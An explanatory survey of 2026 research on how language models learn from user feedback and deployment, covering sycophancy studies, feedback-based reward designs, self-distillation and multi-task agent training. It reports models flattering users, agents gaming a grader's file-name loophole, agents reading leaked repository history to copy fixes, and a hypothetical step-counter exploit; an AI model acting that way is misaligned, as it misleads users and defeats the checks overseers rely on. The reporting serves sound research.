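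Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training can do with such users but not how common such users are. The models were also small by current standards, although larger ones with up to 27 billion weights behaved similarly. The GPT-4o episode later supported a milder version of the warning, since users approved of a model that served them worse. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported that its model had singled out susceptible people, and neither described a test that would have detected this. Later research also supports the doubts about filtering. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite two 2026 studies in which carefully filtered training data still produced sycophancy, and conclude that no fix during training is yet established.

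### A reward with two levels

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured results, but they recognise that no single measure could guide a general assistant. They propose a reward function that selects and combines measures according to the user's goal. It might combine heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the function over time.

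Write $r_\phi(x)$ for the reward that the function with settings $\phi$ gives to measured results $x$, and $F$ for the user's feedback. In simplified form, the proposal has two levels:

$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_\phi(x)\big], \qquad\quad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\big[F\big]$$

The lower level trains the agent's policy to improve the measured results, and the upper level searches for settings that lead to good feedback.

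In the café example, the measured result might be the user's savings after a year. An agent rewarded for those savings gains nothing by praising a bad plan, so it should mention the rent. This is better than rewarding each answer with a click. The user's feedback can also do less harm, because it influences which measure is chosen and doesn't reward particular sentences.

However, the agent's ultimate goal is still to please the user. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that human feedback can be viewed as the agent's overall objective. Suppose the reward function can also include how pleasant the user finds each conversation, and the user reports their satisfaction every week. Settings that favour pleasant conversations will probably earn better reports than those that favour savings, so the system will gradually shift toward pleasantness. By the time the café fails, the user may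 have sent 50 favourable reports. If the user reported only at the end of the year, the same procedure would favour savings. The proposal thus moves the problem to the upper-level feedback unless users give it after they know the results, and Silver and Sutton don't specify when users should give it.

Their distinction between grounded rewards and advance judgement doesn't fully solve this. They count "likes" as grounded signals. A thumbs-up for a joke is grounded because the joke has already had its effect, but the same button also records a thumbs-up for business advice, which is an advance judgement made by the user instead of an expert. In other cases, such as comforting a grieving person, there may be no later result to measure. Meta's hearts increased most in emotional conversations of this kind.

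Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a faulty reward step by step, as they would fix a target that others were gaming, but they acknowledge "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The GPT-4o episode partly supports them. OpenAI reversed the update within days, and user feedback helped it see that it should. But the correction depended on staff who interpreted that feedback and were willing to overrule favourable test results. A system that automatically adjusted its reward to raise thumbs-up rates might well have kept the flattery.

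Agents can also game measured results. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. He accepts that developers can fix such faults in today's systems by changing the reward and trying again, but argues that this will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. The ChatGPT case can't settle whether he is right, because GPT-4o did nothing to prevent its own replacement.

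### Flattery in current models

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later added a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy, as described in OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5. Recent models do very well on simple tests, such as whether they keep a correct answer when a user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found 0% sycophancy in 22 of 24 results, which it attributes to the tests having become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

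Subtler forms of sycophancy remain. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 102 models for advice on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, and told them which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency showed no significant trend since 2024. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of ten models, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Many of the models validated users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work.

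Biased advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 1,500 people make decisions from a set of 30, with or without a chatbot. On average, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported what the person was already inclined to do. The chatbot still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also made answers more accurate on questions that had a correct one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of arguments supporting the person's inclination rose to 77%, and people's choices no longer moved closer together.

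Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. This is evidence that users don't always reward more flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like. But their participants worked through assigned decisions in chats of about three minutes, while Meta's users gave their extra hearts mainly in conversations about relationships and companionship, where people may want something different. Study participants who seldom used AI benefited less from the chatbot's moderating effect, perhaps because they hadn't learned to discount its agreement.

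Longer conversations expose more sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. The share of conversations in which a model gave way or was sycophantic in another way ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. These rates probably overstate sycophancy in everyday use, because the researchers designed the conversations to provoke it and favoured scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

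An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 3.1%, but it also made all eight models colder. In separate conversations testing whether a model acknowledged the feelings a user had shared, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, reduced its sycophancy rate to 8.2% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests. They also advise against using their automated judge as a reward, because a model trained that way would learn to score well with the judge.

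## Learning from one attempt and a user's reply

Live users rarely score an answer or let a model try the same task twice, which rules out methods that compare groups of attempts. But a user's next message often shows what was wrong with an answer, such as code that crashes or text that is too long. Several methods from 2026 train a model on a single attempt and the user's reply, and sometimes on a corrected version of the work.

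### One model as teacher and student

A language model can often fix its answer when given the user's complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability for training. The method runs the same model twice over an existing answer. As the student, the model gets only the conversation up to that answer. As the teacher, it also gets the user's reply, placed before the answer with a note that this is a future message and should guide the response. The teacher assigns its own probability to each token of the original answer rather than writing a new answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information.

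Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for the answer, $y_{<i}$ for the part of it before token $i$, and $o$ for the user's reply. The loss that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The bar means the trainer holds the teacher fixed during each update.

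In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted YES or NO only. Suppose the student and the teacher both give "YES" a probability of 0.9, so there is nothing to correct at the first token. After "YES", suppose only two continuations are possible, with these invented probabilities:

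| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (the answer continues) | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 |
| End of the answer | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.10 |

The divergence at this point is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about 1.03. In practice, the researchers use only the tokens in the recorded answer and weight each by its log ratio, which produces the same update on average when the student wrote the answer. The comma gets −1.95 and becomes less likely, while "YES" gets 0. The log ratio replaces GRPO's advantage, but it can be calculated from a single attempt and gives each token its own value.

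The note to the teacher is important because the method works only if the model treats the complaint as advice about what to write. A model that merely predicted text might instead treat the complaint as evidence that the answer contained extra words, since few people would object to a bare YES, and so make those words more likely.

If the reply has nothing to do with the answer, the student and the teacher should hardly differ. The researchers checked this with a user who asked for an email and then typed a multiplication problem, and the log ratios stayed close to zero.

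### What real conversations taught the models

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Kleine Buening's group trained on 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 exchanges) from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat in which users' messages contain feedback, such as a correction. The group also trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights.

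| Test | Before | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

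The gains are modest, and the smallest differences may be noise, since the results have no margins of error. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret users' replies. The loss on mathematics and code fits that conclusion better than the AlpacaEval gain does, because that gain was the largest in the experiment.

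WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data were off-policy. The experiment shows that a model can learn from complaints about another model's answers, but it didn't test what happens when people keep reacting to each new version of the model in training.

The researchers studied this with simulated users, one of whom liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones.

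This is encouraging for Patel's question of whether a model can learn from a single user through weight updates, since one person could provide 50 exchanges. But adapting to a preference for short answers requires only a small change in the model's existing behavior, which is much easier than learning how a company works. The same language model also simulated the user and judged the result, with instructions to ignore whether the answers were correct.

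### When users correct the work themselves

When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistant's answers in the WildFeedback conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Imitation works better when the example is the user's correction. In *Echo*, Dong and colleagues at Tencent trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers ended up with. When the software requests a suggestion, it records the text just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes either passage, then takes the code now between the two passages as a training example. Another language model trims the example to the length of one suggestion, and further checks remove passwords and faulty code.

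More than 10,000 people used the tool each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. The main training set contained only 50,000 examples, so Tencent could be selective. Acceptance also rose among customers outside the company, from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. Inside Tencent, however, the model's share of the code written rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The internal results compare successive months, so other changes may have contributed.

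As with the edits that Cursor's users keep, the final code isn't always good, and the model learns any quick workarounds in it as correct answers. The approach also works only when users finish the task by hand. For example, someone who dislikes a hotel booking will complain or cancel it, but won't rewrite the agent's 200 steps.

### Writing down lessons and training them in

Many records contain no reply from a user, only an agent's actions and the software's responses, such as an error message. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, designed a method for these records. It assumes that the company training the model can't run the user's software, which is often true of private systems. One round works as follows:

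1. The model works in the user's environment, and the company collects the records.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and adds general lessons from each to a growing list.
3. The company cuts a second set of records at every point where the model had to act. The student writes the next response without the lessons, and a frozen copy of the model that has the lessons acts as the teacher.
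4. The updated model returns to the user's environment, and the next round begins.

With $e$ for the list of lessons, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

This loss is nearly the same as the one for users' replies, with lessons in place of the reply. The student generates a new response $y$, so the training is on-policy even though the company never interacts with the user's environment.

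The researchers, who work at Microsoft, tested the method on small versions of the Frozen Lake and Sokoban puzzles described earlier, without giving the model the rules. Frozen Lake had a three-by-three grid with two holes, and Sokoban had a six-by-six grid with one box. The table shows how often the models solved new puzzles.

| Puzzle and model | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Lessons trained into the weights |
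|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Training the lessons into the weights worked better than showing them to the model. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the second set of records, which lets the student practise in situations that the lessons didn't come from. Success rates rose again in later rounds, and by the third round the Frozen Lake model's responses were about 70% of their original length.

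The written lessons were essential. When the teacher had the raw records instead, the Sokoban model solved only 7.8% of puzzles after training. This supports Patel's point in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people get better at a job by keeping a handful of insights, not by memorising every day's transcript. The small Frozen Lake model also learned more from its own lessons than from those of a model more than twice its size. It reached only 22.7% with the larger model's lessons, which may have described strategies it couldn't carry out.

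The researchers used IFEval, a test of instruction-following, to check whether training damaged other skills. The score stayed close to its starting level, whereas it fell steadily when they trained the student to copy the teacher's responses. This test alone can't rule out losses in other skills.

The puzzles are also very far from real deployment. Frozen Lake's original rules put the start and goal in opposite corners, which leaves only 21 ways to place two holes on the grid. The 128 test maps must therefore include many repeats.

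An earlier method also lets the model try again. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts a task, reads the feedback, writes a reflection on how to improve, and makes a second attempt with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt. If that attempt earns any reward, the model also learns to produce it without the reflection. In Sokoban, without being told the rules, Qwen3-4B reached an average reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 for ordinary RL with about the same computing power per task. The gain was much smaller for Olmo 3 7B (0.20 compared with 0.04). On questions that required a search tool, the gain was at most 11 points.

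This method needs a score for both attempts and a reset between them. Users offer something similar when they ask for a second draft of an email, but not when their agent has paid for the wrong hotel. In a Microsoft post with the same title, Shi, Chen and colleagues hope that agents will use the method to learn how individual people like to work, but the experiments didn't include any people.

### One judged attempt and seven private ones

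An agent whose work consists of files can create the missing attempts itself. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a test for this situation. It has 2,000 tasks in AI research, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and 2,200 in office work, such as turning customer-retention data into a formatted spreadsheet. Many tasks draw on the same files and skills, so experience with one can help with another.

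Most of the tasks arrive one after another, as they would from an employer. The agent makes one live attempt at each, and a simulated user replies once with a written comment and a score between 0 and 1. The simulated user is a larger language model with a hidden list of criteria. The researchers hold back 200 tasks in each field to test the agent afterwards.

Work without a valid file scores zero. The researchers added this rule because the simulated user sometimes gave partial credit for plain text saved under a Word document's file name, and agents increasingly exploited this during training.

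The group's learning method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), works as follows:

1. The system saves a copy of the workspace before the agent starts.
2. The agent does the task once and receives the user's score and comment.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the live attempt and the feedback, and writes a scoring rubric.
4. The agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the saved workspace, without access to the feedback.
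5. The frozen model scores each of these attempts three times against the rubric, and the median counts.
6. GRPO updates the weights using only these seven attempts.

The user never has to look at the extra attempts. SRE leaves the live attempt out of the comparison because the model's scores tend to be higher than the user's. Suppose the user gives the live attempt 0.6 and would have given the other seven 0.5 on average, but the model gives them 0.7. The live attempt was better than usual, but comparing it with the average of all eight scores would give it an advantage of 0.6 − 0.6875 = −0.0875. In a check of 100 tasks, 54 live attempts should have had a clearly positive advantage, and mixing the scores made it negative for 29 of them.

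When only the seven private attempts are compared, generosity toward all of them does no harm. If the model's score for attempt $k$ is

$$\hat{r}_k = R_k + b + e_k$$

where $R_k$ is the score the user would have given, the shared error $b$ disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The individual error $e_k$ remains. If it never exceeds $\epsilon$ in either direction, the attempt with the highest score from the model is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best attempt in the group. In the same 100 tasks, the private attempts were worth 29.9 points out of 100 on average and the best of each seven was worth 60.1. The attempts that the model ranked first were worth 50.2, so its judgement was imperfect but useful.

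The table shows results for Gemma4-E4B, a small model that people can run on their own machines. CASCADE and EvoSkill store experience as text without changing the model's weights. REINFORCE++ updates the weights using only the live attempts and the user's scores.

| Method | Research: change during the stream | Research: score on new tasks | Office: change during the stream | Office: score on new tasks |
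|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE scored highest throughout, although it beat stored examples by only 1.2 points in office work. It also scored highest on three outside tests of agents, and the model's average on seven general tests didn't fall noticeably. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, also improved with SRE.

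Most of this improvement came from practising on the user's kind of work rather than from the user's feedback, which the method calls an "anchor". When Tan and colleagues had the frozen model write its rubrics from the task descriptions alone, SRE still reached 37.4 on the research tasks. The feedback added 3.8 points, about a fifth of the total gain of 19.9.

Increasing the number of private attempts from three to five raised the score from 33.9 to 36.5. Both scores were slightly below that of REINFORCE++, which makes no extra attempts. Learning from one reliable user score therefore worked about as well as learning from five attempts that the model scored itself.

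After 100 research tasks, the agent was hardly better than the frozen model, but it reached 28.1 after 200 tasks and 34.6 after 500. Someone who assigned ten tasks every working day would wait more than two weeks for a noticeable improvement.

SRE works only when a computer can save the task's starting point, which rules out negotiating a refund with an airline.

### Density, checkers and cost

These methods differ from ordinary RL in how much they extract from each attempt and in what they need to do so.

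| Method | What it needs | Training signal | Checker or score | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Several attempts at one task | One number per attempt | Required | The extra attempts |
| Self-distillation from replies | The user's next message | One value per token | None | A second pass over the answer |
| Online Experiential Learning | Records with text feedback | A comparison at every token | None | Writing lessons and new responses |
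| Echo | The user's finished work | The corrected text itself | None, but a model filters the examples | Tracking and cleaning edits |
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | Text feedback and a second attempt | Rewards, plus the text of successful retries | Required | Reflections and retries |
| SRE | One user response and a saved workspace | Seven numbers per task | One user score, then the model's own rubric | Seven attempts and 21 scorings |

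For a 300-token answer, self-distillation provides 300 values, one per token, while GRPO provides one for the whole answer. But all 300 depend on how the teacher interprets a single reply. If that interpretation is wrong, the student learns from wrong token-by-token corrections.

Dense signals did poorly on DEAL's long tasks. Tan's group tried self-distillation on the same seven private attempts, with the user's feedback as the teacher's extra information. The model scored 26.1 on new research tasks, far below SRE's 41.2. Patel describes a weakness that may explain this result. The teacher's advice is useful up to the student's first serious mistake, but everything after that follows a path the teacher wouldn't have taken. In the conference trip example, the teacher could flag the outdated address at step 31 but would have little useful advice about the next 169 steps of a booking near the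 wrong venue. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onward.

An independent comparison also gives reason for caution. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten self-distillation methods against GRPO in four simulated environments, with models of two, four and nine billion weights. The teachers' extra information came from sources such as a library of skills, not from users, and most of the methods combined this information with ordinary rewards. All ten beat GRPO in at least one of the twelve combinations of environment and model size, but only two had a higher average across them (54.3 and 51.3, compared with 49.7 for GRPO). Each method was trained only once per combination, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

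Some runs also collapsed before reaching a good result. One method reached 60% success on household tasks at step 35, fell to 4.3% or less between steps 45 and 70, and finished at 79.3%. A company that released each new version would have given its customers an almost useless agent for a quarter of the run, though in a laboratory only the final result matters.

Extra computing power didn't reliably help either. In 112 of 120 comparisons with GRPO, the other method took longer, and in 58 of those it also did worse. SRE's overhead was moderate by comparison. Its research run took 192.5 GPU-hours, or about six and a half minutes of GPU time per task, compared with 144.2 for REINFORCE++. Doubling REINFORCE++'s updates to match SRE's computing power raised its score only to 38.4.

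### Misunderstood, mistaken and malicious replies

A teacher can pass on only what the model could have done after reading the reply. If a user writes that the tax calculation is wrong and the model doesn't know the right rule, self-distillation can make the wrong calculation less likely but can't supply the correct one. A bare "this doesn't work" gives the teacher even less information. Larger models should be better at interpreting feedback, but none of the models trained in these experiments had more than nine billion weights.

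Users can also be wrong. Suppose a model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user insists it's Sydney. If the teacher defers to the user, training makes the correct answer less likely, and a misconception that many users share will repeatedly push the weights in the same direction. Kleine Buening's group proves that, under strong assumptions about how users choose their replies and how the model interprets them, the method in effect maximises the user's hidden reward. That is reassuring if users want accurate answers, but if they want agreement, the method would train the kind of flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw, even without a thumbs-up button.

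A malicious user could reward evasive or unsafe answers over many conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this feedback from honest feedback. They suggest giving the teacher principles for interpreting feedback, but didn't test this.

SRE has some protection, because the model that writes the rubric also reads the original task. Tan's group replaced the user's comments with deliberately misleading ones on 80% of the tasks. After 320 tasks the agent scored 29.0, still slightly above the 28.2 it reached without feedback. However, the numerical scores remained accurate, which a dishonest user's wouldn't be.

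Results varied between individual cases. One false comment asked for a report instead of the required data file and supplied an invented figure, but the rubric kept the original requirements. Another told the agent to reverse a ranking that the task had clearly defined, and one rubric item included the error. Trusting the task over the reply can also be a mistake, because real users do change their minds. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet may later realise they need a report.

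### Practice in a simulation the model builds

SRE can copy a folder of files, but much of a user's situation exists outside the computer. Patel suggests a more speculative solution, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of the situation it encountered, practise there, and update its weights with whatever worked. Users of coding agents can already ask the agent to summarise a long session. Patel suggests they could instead tell it to dream, and it would use a lot of computing power to rehearse for their particular work.

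Patel cites EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games, as a precedent. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice with the same practice, because it played dozens of simulated games for every real step. It needed little real experience but a lot of computation. He accepts that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

A simulation gives an agent more attempts but no new facts about the user's situation. Suppose a store refuses a refund, and the agent concludes that the reason was a missing receipt. It builds a simulated store that always asks for receipts and practises 10,000 refunds there. If the real store refused because the item was on final sale, practising attaching receipts won't make the agent better at getting refunds. The agent could catch the mistake by testing whether the simulation predicts the outcomes of real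 refund requests that weren't used to build it. But if the user requests only three refunds a year, the agent would have hardly any outcomes to check.

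## Agents that keep working without a reset

The private attempts in Tan's experiments all began from a saved copy of the workspace. An assistant in daily use instead takes on one task after another in the same session, among the files, messages and mistakes left by earlier tasks. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents cope with this and then trained a model to do it better.

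### The same tasks with and without a reset

The researchers, most of them at Meta, ran the same tasks in two ways. In independent runs, the agent starts each task in a fresh session. In sequential runs, it works through a series of tasks in one session, keeping its conversation and files. The graders are also the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the accumulated history.

One of the two tests, GAIA2, simulates a smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent gets up to 20 tasks in a row, and its changes to the phone persist. Froger and colleagues ordered the tasks so that doing one correctly never makes a later one impossible, but an appointment the agent wrongly deletes is gone for the rest of the session. In the other test, SWE-Bench Pro, the agent makes up to 40 repairs per repository to real software. The code returns to the right version before each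 repair, so only the conversation and the agent's own files persist.

The table shows how three models' results changed, in percentage points, without resets. "Every time" is the share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts on GAIA2 or all three on SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model | GAIA2 search: average | GAIA2 search: every time | GAIA2 actions: average | GAIA2 actions: every time | SWE-Bench Pro: average | SWE-Bench Pro: every time |
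|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −6.3 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | +5.0 | −2.7 | −13.7 | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 | −16.3 | −6.3 | −8.4 | −6.1 | −10.7 |

Average success fell substantially only for DeepSeek v4 Pro, but consistency fell in eight of the nine comparisons. Suppose a model solves one task in all three attempts and another in only one of three. If it later solves each task in two of three attempts, its average is still 67%, but it no longer solves either task every time. A user deciding which tasks they can safely hand over needs to know the model's consistency.

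All three models also did less work per task, producing 20–60% fewer tokens. On GAIA2, the drop began with the second task, long before the context filled up. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened fewer files because they already knew the repository, and they lost almost no accuracy. Other shortcuts caused errors. In one GAIA2 session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in its folder, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the hidden limit still in place. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed stopping point like this one, and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked whether they had every record. The comparison is observational, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

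Agents that work without resets can also keep using an exploit once they find it. In a pilot run excluded from the results, a faulty setup left the repository's hidden history readable. Agents found the official fixes there during the first tasks and reached 100% success by the third. The exploit never appeared in independent runs, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

The agents did worse with a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. By default the window held 200,000 tokens, and the harness summarised older history as it filled. With a million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, the agents kept nearly everything, and their scores were below their independent results by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. On GAIA2, a small window of 32,000 tokens led to frequent summaries that lost details. Two of the models wrote more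 in sequence than in isolation because they had to work those details out again.

### Training on chains of tasks

Ordinary RL gives an agent no practice with leftover history, because every attempt starts clean. Froger and colleagues' sequential RL, or Seq-RL, moves the practice into a long session. They applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, using tasks that people had written in the style of GAIA2:

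1. The original model works through a series of tasks until the session is about 100,000 tokens long. It fails about three-quarters of them, so the history contains plenty of mistakes.
2. The system saves the conversation, the files and the simulated phone.
3. From this saved state, the model makes eight separate continuations, each covering the next six tasks without a reset.
4. Each task earns a reward for its own result and a smaller one for the results of the tasks after it.
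5. An update similar to GRPO compares the continuations and changes the weights. It counts only tokens that the model wrote during the six tasks, including any summaries of its history.

If $r_i$ is the score on task $i$ of $N = 6$, the reward for every task except the last is

$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15 \cdot \frac{1}{N-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} r_j$$

If the agent completes the first task perfectly, but with the script that stops at 130 contacts, and then averages 0.4 on the other five tasks, the first task earns 0.85 + 0.06 = 0.91. With a script that checks for missing records, the later average might be 0.8, and the first task would earn 0.85 + 0.12 = 0.97. The update therefore favours work that leaves the session in a better state for later tasks.

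The model learned much more from the same 9,600 tasks in this form. In fresh sessions it already did fairly well, and its average score rose only from 0.537 to 0.555 during training. After a long history, its score rose from 0.232 to 0.443. The next table shows average success in persistent sessions and the gap between persistent and fresh sessions on SWE-Bench Pro. The two middle versions each use half of the method.

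| Training | GAIA2 search | GAIA2 actions | SWE-Bench Pro | Gap on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 84.4% | 25.6% | −20.2 points |
| Single tasks in fresh sessions | 87.9% | 82.1% | 24.4% | −21.9 points |
| Single tasks after a long history | 92.1% | 85.1% | 41.3% | −6.3 points |
| Chains of six in fresh sessions | 90.1% | 85.1% | 36.9% | −10.7 points |
| Seq-RL | 92.5% | 86.3% | 42.0% | −6.0 points |

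The differences on GAIA2 are small compared with their margins of error. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is large, even though the training included no software engineering and used a different harness. Before training, the model gradually stopped testing its repairs as a session went on and sometimes submitted no repair. After Seq-RL, it ran tests in 2.7 turns per task, up from 1.1.

Most of the improvement came from practising after a long history. Adding the chains mainly reduced the model's token use, by 21–41%. The reward for later tasks added less than three points on each test, and the margins of error overlapped.

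Seq-RL also helped on MemoryArena, a test in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Success on its physics problems rose from 35% to 55%, while training on single tasks lowered it to 25%. The progress score in travel planning rose from 3.1 to only 10.3 out of 100.

These results support both sides of the earlier argument about checkable tasks. Practice on isolated tasks didn't prepare the model for long sessions, as Patel suspected. But practice in long sessions with phone apps did improve its work in long sessions with code, so developers may be able to fix much of this weakness by building better practice environments. Froger and colleagues trained only one fairly small model, so it's unclear how far these results apply to the largest models.

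Seq-RL itself depends on resets, because it runs eight continuations from a saved state. It also needs a checker for every task, and it took about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with 15,000 for single tasks. Training makes the model better at using its history, but the weights are then fixed again, and the history is still stored outside them.

### The memory cost of a long context

The context is the simplest place for an agent to keep its experience. The agent has an exact record and can learn immediately from a single example. But this takes a lot of working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in the context, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

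In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Its cache grows by about 320 KB per token, so a million tokens would need

$$320\ \text{KB} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 320\ \text{GB}$$

That is more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights occupy. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each separate session needs its own cache. Training stores far less per token. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives

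$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{15 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token. Patel considers this compression an advantage because it favours general insights over details.

The ratio compares storage space, not knowledge. As plain text, a million tokens take up only about 4 MB, and training text is very repetitive. Newer designs also shrink the cache or look back at only part of the text, though Froger and colleagues suggest that such a design could be one reason DeepSeek v4 Pro handled long histories worse than the other two models.

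### Notes that help and notes that mislead

Notes take up very little space, and people can read, correct and delete them. But the agent has to predict what will matter, find the right note later and recognise when it is out of date.

Researchers at Berkeley, Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison built an independent test of this. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, created six series of tasks, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats, and halfway through, a migration changes some of them. The researchers compare each system with a copy that forgets everything between tasks:

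$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{none}}}$$

An agent that scores 0.6 without memory and 0.7 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.1/0.4 = 25%.

The best system kept the whole history in context. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gained 25.4%, compared with 18.2% for the same model with a notepad. With GPT-5.4, full context gained 20.1%, about the same as the 20.2% for Mem0, a system that extracts and retrieves facts automatically. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as full context. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

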